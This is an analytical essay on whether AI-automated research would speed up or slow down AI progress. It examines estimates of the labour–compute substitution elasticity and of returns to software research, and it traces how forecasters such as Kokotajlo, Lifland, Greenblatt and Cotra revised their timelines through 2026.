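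Davidson also estimates ρ from the maximum speed-up that extra research labour could produce. He asks how fast algorithms would improve if a company suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers and the same chips as today. He finds a maximum below ten times today's pace implausible, and one below thirty times somewhat implausible, so he concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

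Other people's intuitions suggest a lower ρ. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, though they stressed how unsure they were. If these are the largest speed-ups that even unlimited labour could produce, and labour and compute have equal shares, ρ lies between −1 and −0.23, entirely below Davidson's range. But the researchers were not necessarily picturing unlimited labour.

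Davidson's inference also depends on his compute share of one-half. At two-thirds, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 7.6, which he would reject as implausible. An opinion about the maximum pace limits the combination of ρ and the share, so it is weak evidence about ρ until someone has measured the share.

### More labour per chip than anyone has tried

Even a precise estimate of σ from today's companies might not apply to automated research. Davidson notes that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while automation could raise that ratio by several orders of magnitude. The formula holds σ constant across that whole range because this simplifies the mathematics.

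AI companies have mostly been increasing compute per researcher, so Whitfill and Wu's data show what companies do when chips become plentiful relative to people. Automation would do the opposite, making chips scarce relative to researchers, human and artificial. In the runs of Kwa's model where automation comes around 2030, each human or AI coder has much less compute than a coder has today.

Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because, after a sudden influx of workers, firms are at first stuck with production methods designed for the old mix of inputs, and later invent methods that suit the new one. Over the long run, σ may be close to 1. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might get through this reorganisation in days or weeks. If he is right, a σ measured over a year in a human laboratory is too low for them. But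 testing the new methods would take compute.

The usual estimates also count workers without adjusting for their ability. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if every employee were as good as its best one instead of its median one. This suggests that smarter researchers get more out of each experiment. If so, estimates based on headcount overstate the compute bottleneck. But eight guesses about the range of human talent are weak evidence about researchers more capable than any human.

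AI researchers also run on chips, which makes it harder for their labour to make up for scarce compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to take some away from experiments to run more AI researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Few timeline models include the tradeoff between AI researchers and experiments. Tadepalli, for instance, counts only the compute that AI researchers run on and leaves experiments to future work.

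### Giving research teams different amounts of compute

Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and list three ways to get better evidence. The best and most expensive is for a company to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper version of this experiment uses AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

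The table compares a team that gets double its usual compute with one that gets 1% of its usual compute, with labour unchanged in both cases. The formula shows what each case could reveal.

| σ | Compute share | Pace with double the compute | Pace with 1% of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1/2 | 147% | 35% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 141% | 10% |
| 0.71 | 1/2 | 138% | 4% |
| 1 | 2/3 | 159% | 5% |

Questions about doubling would provide almost no evidence about σ, because managers would have to distinguish a 38% gain from one of 41% or 47%, and people judge their own productivity much less accurately than that. Their answers would be more useful for estimating the compute share, since varying it changes the gain from 41% to 59%. Doubling both inputs would test whether research has constant returns to scale, as the formula assumes.

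Severely cutting a team's compute would provide much more evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. A company could try this without automated researchers, since a team with 1% of its usual compute has a hundred times the usual labour per chip. The result alone would be ambiguous, because a drop to 4% or 5% of the team's normal pace could mean either that σ is below 1 and labour and compute have equal shares, or that σ is 1 and compute has a larger share. Combining the cut with a test of doubling could distinguish the two cases.

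The teams would need months to adapt, or the trial would measure only the short-run σ. The company would also need a way to score their discoveries. A trick that works in a tiny experiment may fail in a large model, so someone would have to retest the low-budget team's ideas at full size. Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on whether small-scale results carry over in this way. If most of the ideas held up, near-frontier experiments would look less essential and the first version more credible. Only a few companies can afford such tests at the frontier.

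Trials with AI labour are the easiest to extend to extreme ratios of labour to compute, since experimenters can add agents at will. In the closest published work, METR (2026) had AI agents try to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most of the six runs. These figures may overstate compute's share of a well-spent budget, because METR gave the agents constant access to a large set of chips and thinks they ran experiments wastefully. The study was designed to find the budget at which people become better value than agents, not to test what happens when compute is scarce.

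Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials to estimate σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still listed such experiments among the data they wanted from companies. No trial that randomised research teams' compute appears to have been published by late 2026, though an AI company could have run one privately.

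## Whether automated research would accelerate or slow down

When AI does all of a company's research, better software lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips. But each improvement also leaves fewer easy ones to find. Progress speeds up if the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty, and slows down if they don't.

### The condition for acceleration

Kwa's equation gives the growth rate of software efficiency S as

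S′/S = L^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

where L is research labour, C is the compute for experiments and β expresses how much harder improvements get. Suppose that C stays fixed and AIs do all the work. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to S. Putting S in place of L gives

S′/S ∝ S^(α − β)

The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if α is larger than β, and falls if α is smaller. Forecasters usually state this as a ratio, r = α/β, called the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. At r = 1.2, doubling the input yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency, and so AI labour grows by more than the input did.

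Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − α) times as long as the one before. The table is based on the assumptions that α is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes a month.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | 7% longer |
| Time for 10 doublings | 7.5 months | 14 months |
| Time for 20 doublings | 11 months | 42 months |
| Time for infinitely many | 15 months | Never |

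Software can't improve without limit, so the equation must fail before the fifteenth month in the left-hand column. Still, a difference of 0.2 in β determines whether research speeds up or slows down, and nobody knows β that precisely. Kwa's range for β is 0.3 to 1, so with Greenblatt's value of 0.55 for α, r could be anything from 0.55 to 1.8.

### What past research suggests

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in research effort with gains in software efficiency. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, does this for five kinds of software. The data are best for chess, because the developers of the chess program Stockfish test every proposed change. The number of tests shows how much research they do, and each change brings a measured gain in playing strength. For the other four, the only measure of effort is how many people published in the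 field.

| Software | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 (90% interval) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 (90% interval) |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 (90% interval) |
| SAT solvers, which solve logic problems | 1.28 to 6.90 (90% interval) |

Only the interval for SAT solvers excludes an r of 1. The median estimates for all four of the less well documented fields are above 1, but Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that each rests on a single data point, the field's average rate of progress. One point can't show whether the equation fits. Epoch AI gives more weight to chess, where r is probably a little under 1. Economists have estimated r at about 0.3 for the whole US economy, so the returns to software research at least seem unusually high.

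Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added an estimate for language models. They measured research effort by published papers, and their central estimate was above 1 and higher than for computer vision, though very uncertain. Counting only papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, transformers use a kind of shortcut between layers that came from research on images.

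They also estimated r from OpenAI's own inputs. From 2022 to 2025, the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while algorithms improved about threefold a year. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate of algorithms by that of research input gives an r of 0.96. This leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, and including it would raise the estimate. But *Estimating Idea Production* found that dividing growth rates probably overstates r substantially for chess, the one field where the data allow a better method.

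A more important correction accounts for the growth of compute. Compute and labour both grew in the past, so the historical ratio measures (α + ζ)/β. If compute stays fixed while AI labour grows, the relevant ratio is α/β. With labour accounting for a third of research input, Ho and Whitfill would divide every estimate by three. That would bring their central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models below 1. The estimate from OpenAI's inputs would fall to 0.32, about the same as for the US economy.

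The correction takes this form only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. If the elasticity is lower, fixed compute would cap the pace of research, regardless of the past value of r.

### Davidson and Houlden's adjustments

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from Epoch AI's central estimate for computer vision and adjusted it forward about six years, to the point where AI takes over research.

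| Step | r after it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 | Data, with a wide interval |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers can't move on to bigger hardware | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured rates |
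| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 | A guess at the limits of software |

The second row is an attempt to express gains in ability as an equivalent increase in the number of copies. A company that trains a model with twice the effective compute gets a smarter model and can also run more copies. The small experiments suggest that the gain in ability is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, while the productivity studies suggest 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden settled on 2.

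The step from 3 to 1.7 is less well founded than it looks. It multiplies r by 9/16, the ratio of Epoch AI's halving time for image recognition to Hernandez and Brown's. Davidson and Houlden attribute the whole gap to Hernandez and Brown's use of a fixed standard of performance, but Epoch AI's own data at nearly the same standard contradict that explanation. Without this step, the final estimate would be 2.1 instead of 1.2.

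Davidson and Houlden may reduce r too little to account for compute. They cut it by a quarter, partly because the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't grown in recent years. Elsewhere in the same model, they assume that labour makes up half of research input. Applying that share here would halve r, and applying Ho and Whitfill's share would cut it by two-thirds. The table keeps all the other steps the same.

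| Cut for fixed compute | Final r | Probability that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 58% |
| Half | 0.8 | 39% |
| Two-thirds | 0.5 | 21% |

The probabilities follow Davidson and Houlden in letting r range from a third of the central estimate to three times it, here 0.4 to 3.6, distributed uniformly on a log scale. Changing one disputed step is enough to make acceleration improbable.

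An r below 1 would still allow a burst of fast progress. Davidson and Houlden start their simulations when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that this alone would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. By their count, software had been doubling every three months, so at the median it would start doubling every 11 days. If r were 0.6, each doubling would then take about 15% longer than the last. Even so, software would double 12 or 13 times in the first year, compared with four times a year before.

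Combining their uncertainties, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten years into one. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

### A different route through research taste

The AI Futures Project expects a fast acceleration to come mainly from better research taste. A company with fixed compute can run only so many experiments, however many AI researchers it has, but a researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment.

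In the AI Futures Model, three inputs determine whether better taste alone could keep research accelerating: how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how fast ideas get harder to find. With the median values of December 2025, it couldn't, because each doubling of AI's uplift to research took 20% longer than the last. Doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as fast as in the older *AI 2027* model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

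These figures describe doublings of uplift, so comparing them with Davidson and Houlden's requires a rough conversion. In the equation for S, fully automated research has an uplift proportional to S^α, so each doubling of uplift takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Doublings that each take 20% longer than the last correspond to an r of about 0.8, and doublings that each take 0.7 times as long correspond to an r of about 2.

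| | Median r | Probability of acceleration | Probability of r above about 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 58% | 25% |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 0.8 | 38% | 17% |

The medians fall on opposite sides of 1, but the two distributions overlap a great deal. Both groups think research could plausibly either accelerate or slow down.

The December 2025 model was less aggressive than *AI 2027* mostly because of its input for how quickly AI's research taste improves. The modellers had no measurements of taste, so they looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. Taste could improve more slowly than those skills because feedback on a choice of experiment is slow and expensive, or it could improve quickly once companies train for it.

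In August 2026, Lifland raised two of his research-taste inputs because of an evaluation by P-Zero Research. His value for how quickly AI's taste improves rose from 2.1 to 2.3, and his ratio between top and median researchers rose from 3.7 to 4. Halstead drew on the same evaluation for his values of 2.69 and 4.35, while Kokotajlo kept his at 3 and 4. In the preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. P-Zero Research does not appear to have published the evaluation by early December 2026, so outsiders can't judge the tasks or the experts.

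A simplified calculation shows how much such small changes could matter. Suppose that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI's research taste from that of a median researcher to that of a top one. With a ratio of 3.7, the value of each experiment grows as S^0.57. With Lifland's new ratio and 10% faster improvement, it grows as S^0.66. If β were 0.6, each software doubling would take 2% longer than the last under the first exponent and 4% less time under the second. The example deliberately uses a β between the two exponents. At a β of 0.3 or 1, Lifland's revision would change the size of the effect but not whether doublings get longer or shorter.

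Two published benchmarks also try to measure taste. Anthropic's TASTE (2026) tests whether a model agrees with experienced AI safety researchers about which research proposals are better, using cases where the researchers agree with each other. It can't identify an AI with better judgement than the researchers, because it counts disagreement with them as a mistake. *TastyBench* tests how well models predict which papers will gain citations fastest, but citations partly measure how fashionable a topic is. Neither benchmark measures how much more a company would learn from each experiment, which is the input the timeline model requires.

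### How far software can improve

Acceleration also depends on how much room for improvement is left. Davidson and Houlden put the limit at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can do all the research.

Davidson and Houlden assume that this AI takes 10^28 FLOP to train and, like Cotra, put human learning at 10^24. AI training could therefore become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, or anywhere from a hundred to a million times given the uncertainty. They then list ways to do better than a human learner.

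| Improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Only material relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological limits on wiring and signals | 3 to 100 times |
| The best of human genetic variation combined | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
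| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10^10 because 10^14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap.

Only the first row comes from even a rough calculation. Language models make the most efficient use of training compute with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A brain has around 10^14 synapses but lives for only about 10^9 seconds, so by that rule it gets far too little data for its size. A network with the right balance of data and parameters would match its performance with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less compute. However, the rule for language models may not apply to the brain.

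No one has observed gains as large as even Davidson and Houlden's lower limit of a millionfold. The compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, which is less than a thousandth of that limit. Past gains show that an improvement of more than 700-fold was possible in 2019, but they can't show how much more.

The limit affects forecasts long before software reaches it, because Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit on a logarithmic scale. Progress would then stop accelerating after a tenfold gain if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, and after a roughly 460-fold gain if it is 16. They acknowledge that r could instead stay high until software is close to the limit,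 or fall much sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues describe one way it could fall sooner. Suppose that training needs two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Research on that process may accelerate greatly, but even if the process eventually needed no compute at all, training would be only twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to check, as with code that runs a model faster, and least with new network designs. A company's research could therefore accelerate, but only until the easily checked improvements ran out.

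### The shape of the equation

So far, the argument has assumed that the growth rate changes as a power of software efficiency. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that with any power above zero, ability reaches infinity at a finite date. If the growth rate instead rises with the logarithm of ability, growth is always faster than exponential, but ability never reaches infinity.

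Even data covering three orders of magnitude of efficiency gains from automated research could easily fail to distinguish the two. In the earlier case, with α at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the growth rate varies as S^0.1. It doubles as efficiency goes from a thousand to a million times its starting level, and so does a growth rate that follows the logarithm. From a million to a trillion times the starting level, the logarithmic growth rate doubles again, while the other quadruples.

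Ord also argues that the length of each feedback cycle matters more than most models allow. An AI has to finish training before it can help design its successor. If training always takes at least a month, ability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which companies use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Each time the pace of progress doubles, the company gives up one doubling of software to halve its training time. This barely changed their results. But their version lets training time keep shrinking, while Ord expects it to hit a minimum. The difference is probably small over a year or so, but it matters a great deal for forecasts of a jump from human-level AI to the limits of software within weeks.

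### Whether evidence can help before full automation

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that disputes about how to model this stage mattered more than evidence about parameter values. He did not expect much evidence either way in the following year.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a way to measure the feedback loop while AI does only part of the research. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or compute.

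They put the first quantity at about 1, since algorithms and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. The third is about 15 points on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities for each tenfold improvement in algorithms. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. They calculate about 9% from the uplift reported since the launch of coding agents, which makes the product roughly 0.6, though they say it seems to be rising.

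The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms have improved tenfold a year, as Ho guessed in his review for Epoch AI, while research inputs grew threefold, the first quantity is about 2.1. The productivity gain needed per point then drops to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. But the 9% comes largely from people's reports of their own productivity, which have been unreliable. Evidence on parameter values can therefore matter as much here as the choice of model, though the existing evidence isn't good enough to decide the question.

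METR's assessment of Anthropic found progress about twice as fast and no clear bottleneck over the next year. This is weak evidence that r is above 1, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can also produce a large speed-up. With a product of just under 0.6, each gain in research leads to a further gain about 0.6 times as large, then one about 0.35 times the original, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 times the original gain. Anthropic's compute is also growing, whereas r describes what happens when compute stays fixed.

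The finding counts against models in which a shortage of something other than AI labour stops the acceleration almost immediately. It hardly helps to distinguish an r of 0.8 from an r of 1.2, and neither would another year of fast progress with growing compute. Within that range, Kokotajlo's view holds up. Forecasters have to decide how to correct for fixed compute, how to count smarter researchers and how returns decline, and those decisions move r from one side of 1 to the other more easily than any measurement so far. A company could get closer to an answer by keeping one research team's compute fixed for a year or two, giving the team each new generation of AI researchers, and recording whether its improvements came faster or slower each time.

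## Whether forecasters came to agree as the data arrived

If evidence can settle the parameters, forecasters who disagreed at the end of 2025 should have moved closer to agreement during 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project are the best pair to check, because they use the same model, follow the same measurements and keep publishing median dates for the same milestones.

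### Kokotajlo and Lifland

| Published | Kokotajlo's Automated Coder | Lifland's Automated Coder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Over 2 years |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | 2 years |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Not stated |
| November 2026 | Before 2028 | Before 2028 | About a year at most |

The dates in the first two rows come from the AI Futures Project's April update. Lifland himself gave mid-2032 in December, so the first gap may have been a little larger. The last row is inferred from a November forecast by Lifland and colleagues of a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues all now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately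 slows development, and in their model the Automated Coder comes first.

Between December and April, both dates moved by a year and a half or more, but the gap between them hardly changed. The gap grew relative to the time left; Lifland expected to wait about 1.6 times as long as Kokotajlo in December and about 1.9 times as long in April.

After the April update, Lifland explained to a reader where the remaining two years came from. He took Kokotajlo's version of the model and put in his own values.

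| Parameters | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | June 2028 |
| With time horizons doubling every 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| With a required time horizon of 125 years as well, instead of one year | December 2029 |
| All of Lifland's medians | November 2029 |
| Lifland's overall judgement | Mid-2030 |

By April, Lifland and Kokotajlo nearly agreed on the speed of the trend, which METR measures, but they were two years apart, mostly because of parameters without data behind them. The trend's speed accounts for four months of the gap, and the required time horizon accounts for fourteen. Most of the rest comes from Lifland's allowance for what the model leaves out and from his intuition, which Kokotajlo doesn't share, that coding agents have further to go.

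Part of the dispute over the required time horizon is about how to measure it rather than about AI. Lifland thinks that Kokotajlo accepts a lower success rate and that the two count working time differently when many people work on a task in parallel. If ten engineers spend a year on a project, it is a one-year task by one count and a ten-year task by the other.

The gap between the forecasters' dates probably closed because METR's assessment of Anthropic in November showed that progress was about twice as fast as before. The assessment gave no evidence about the required time horizon. When AI improves fast enough, it reaches a one-year threshold and a 125-year threshold only months apart, so two people can agree on a date while still disagreeing about the threshold. If progress slows down again, their dates should move apart again.

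### What moved the dates

In 2025 both forecasters had instead been moving their medians later. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2027 when the group began writing *AI 2027*. He later moved it to 2028, mostly for reasons other than METR's time-horizon graph. Lifland publishes a median for TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI), the group's name for AI that can match the best people in almost any kind of intellectual work. He moved that median to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the *AI 2027* model and METR's finding that AI slowed developers down, and to 2035 in November, when he saw early results from the new model.

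The AI Futures Project broke down the effect of that new model in December 2025. With Lifland's median parameters, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old version to December 2031 in the new one.

| Change | Delay | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | 1 year | 0.6 years from slower growth in 80% time horizons than expected, the rest mostly judgement |
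| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years | Corrected model |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year | Revised projections |
| Compute for experiments counted as an input | 1 year | Corrected model |

New measurements account for 0.6 years out of five. The group acknowledged that even this figure is one-sided, because it is based only on 80% time horizons and the newest model had done well at 50%.

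Lifland's forecast moved much less than the model's output. He had distrusted the old model for no specific reason and had forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, while the model's date was December 2028. By December 2025 he thought 2030 had been the better answer. But if the forecasts of November 2026 are right, the old model's dates were more accurate than its replacement's. Correcting only the errors that somebody has noticed can make a forecast worse. The old equations left out real obstacles, but some parameter values may have been too pessimistic in other ways, which would have partly cancelled that error.

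The April 2026 revision owed much more to data. METR had a new version of its task suite and results for three new models, and both forecasters shortened their doubling time for time horizons, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% time horizon from three years to one, which was a judgement. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 70 minutes is 12.3 doublings short of three years, which would take 68 months at his old doubling time and 49 at his new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another six months. By this rough calculation, about three-quarters of the reduction came from the shorter doubling time, though both effects are smaller in the full model, where doublings get easier.

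Kokotajlo had also written in December that he would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends kept their pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen them if revenue only doubled. He thought the benchmarks were more likely than not to slow down within a year or two. By April, they had kept their pace and Anthropic's revenue was still growing tenfold a year. Because he stated his conditions in advance, it is harder to accuse him of finding reasons afterwards for a date he already wanted.

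In August the group reworked how its model sets the level needed for an Automated Coder, and the forecast dates hardly changed. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also changed the question slightly, by making every forecast conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, the group's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some authors had been assuming there would be none. Some of the shift between the rows of the first table may come from this change.

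By far the largest revision came in November. In August, Kokotajlo, the author with the earliest forecast, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, all the authors thought 2027 likely, and they named METR's report as the biggest single cause of the change. They estimate from the report that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

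One of their calculations shows how to update a model after such a surprise. They left their parameter distributions unchanged but kept only the simulated runs in which AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

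This method applies Bayes' rule by simulation, but it is weak here because even with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 4% of runs had got that far by November. The forecast therefore depends on parameter values that were unlikely under the old priors. When something happens that a model gave such a low probability, the model's equations may be wrong, and discarding runs cannot fix them. The authors looked for such an error, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the work might contain errors.

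### Whether agreement between methods is a reason for confidence

Kokotajlo had been reassured in August that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all led him to about the same date. But he had chosen all the thresholds himself, so the agreement was weak evidence. It also depended on which thresholds he chose. By Lifland's April calculation, requiring a time horizon of 125 years would have moved the time-horizon date more than a year later.

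Kokotajlo added a fourth method, which compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to 75%. At 75% the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Kokotajlo called this another interesting convergence. He made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's and moved it a month earlier.

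The grade is less independent than it seems, because it depends on which quantities go into the average. In February, averaging categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Research uplift had lagged far behind the rest, but by the November estimate it was the quantity running ahead of the scenario.

All four methods had pointed to 2027 or 2028 for the Automated Coder. Three months later, their users expected a harder milestone in 2027. The methods that pointed to 2027 may turn out to be right, but the agreement that gave Kokotajlo extra confidence did not make the forecast more stable.

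The November update again used several methods, this time for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's chart of how much research AI does at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
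| Exponential growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are within about a year and a half of each other. But nearly all of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and the first three methods use METR's estimate of the company's acceleration. If that estimate is too high, all three dates will be too early. The last method relies on people's impressions of their own productivity, which the authors think may be too favourable. Agreement between methods is more convincing when each could be wrong without the others being wrong, for example if one used another company's data.

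### Revisions by other forecasters

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has revised his views in both directions. Early in 2025 he saw reasonably good arguments that progress that year would be very fast, possibly fast enough to reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. That didn't happen, and he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without any very large jump, despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he set out what would have to happen for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by then to come true, and explained why he thought that unlikely.

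Claude Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark about six months after August 2025. In 2026 Redwood Research reported a revision the other way, prompted by how much AI could do on tasks that are easy to check. Greenblatt thought that AI was further along than he had supposed and that it became useful at a lower level of ability. He therefore also expected faster progress in 2026.

Forecasters sometimes revise their views without new data. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, a forecaster who appears to be Greenblatt first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After examining his numbers more closely, he wrote that he was close to Lifland on both the Automated Coder and TED-AI, mainly because he had thought harder about what his views should be. He added that these views weren't very stable. A change of a few months in a forecaster's published median may therefore mean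 very little.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised this to 24 in case the recent faster pace continued. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Seven weeks later, in early March, Opus 4.6 already had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would pass her 80th percentile in September.

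Cotra's error was about the speed of the trend, which data can correct, and did within weeks. METR's November report changed her view much more. She called it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, and thought a naive extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within a year. Her 2020 report had put the median for transformative AI at 2050.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters against eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies. Todd calculates that anyone who expected what these company heads promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well. Todd himself had argued in March 2025 for a significant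 chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and his own forecasts for the end of 2026 also turned out too low.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated the cost of training runs. These two errors are a good reason to distrust their forecasts of AI benchmarks and spending. They are weaker evidence against their forecasts of transformative AI, because a forecaster can underestimate progress on every benchmark and still be right that high scores will change the economy slowly.

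Some people who used to expect a gradual transition have also come to expect a faster one. Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* is a standard argument that AI would take over research gradually. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take control from humans within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

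### Reasons the same report moved people differently

Karthik Tadepalli went in the opposite direction to most forecasters. Two weeks after writing an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, he argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that people, himself included, had moved too fast.

As part of his case, Tadepalli tests the large labour uplifts that Anthropic's staff report by asking what the company would give up to keep its AI. Under Greenblatt's formula for how labour and compute combine, a labour uplift of 7 makes research 2.9 times as fast, and losing 91% of the compute for experiments slows it by the same factor. So if the uplift were 7, Anthropic should prefer losing 90% of that compute to losing its best models. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree.

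OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and their median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same formula, cutting compute by 30% slows research to 85% of its former speed, and a labour uplift of about 1.3 makes up the loss. Tadepalli calculates that uplifts of that size would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, though he expects the true effect to be larger.

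The two numbers come from different companies and measure different things. Anthropic's staff compared working with AI to working without it, while OpenAI's compared a new model to one that was already useful. Still, 1.3 is so far below 7 that it is a good reason not to take the polls literally. Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models caught up on public benchmarks, although the company reports research automation more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic. If automated research were already decisive, a company with less of it should have fallen behind, though a gap may remain between the companies' unreleased models.

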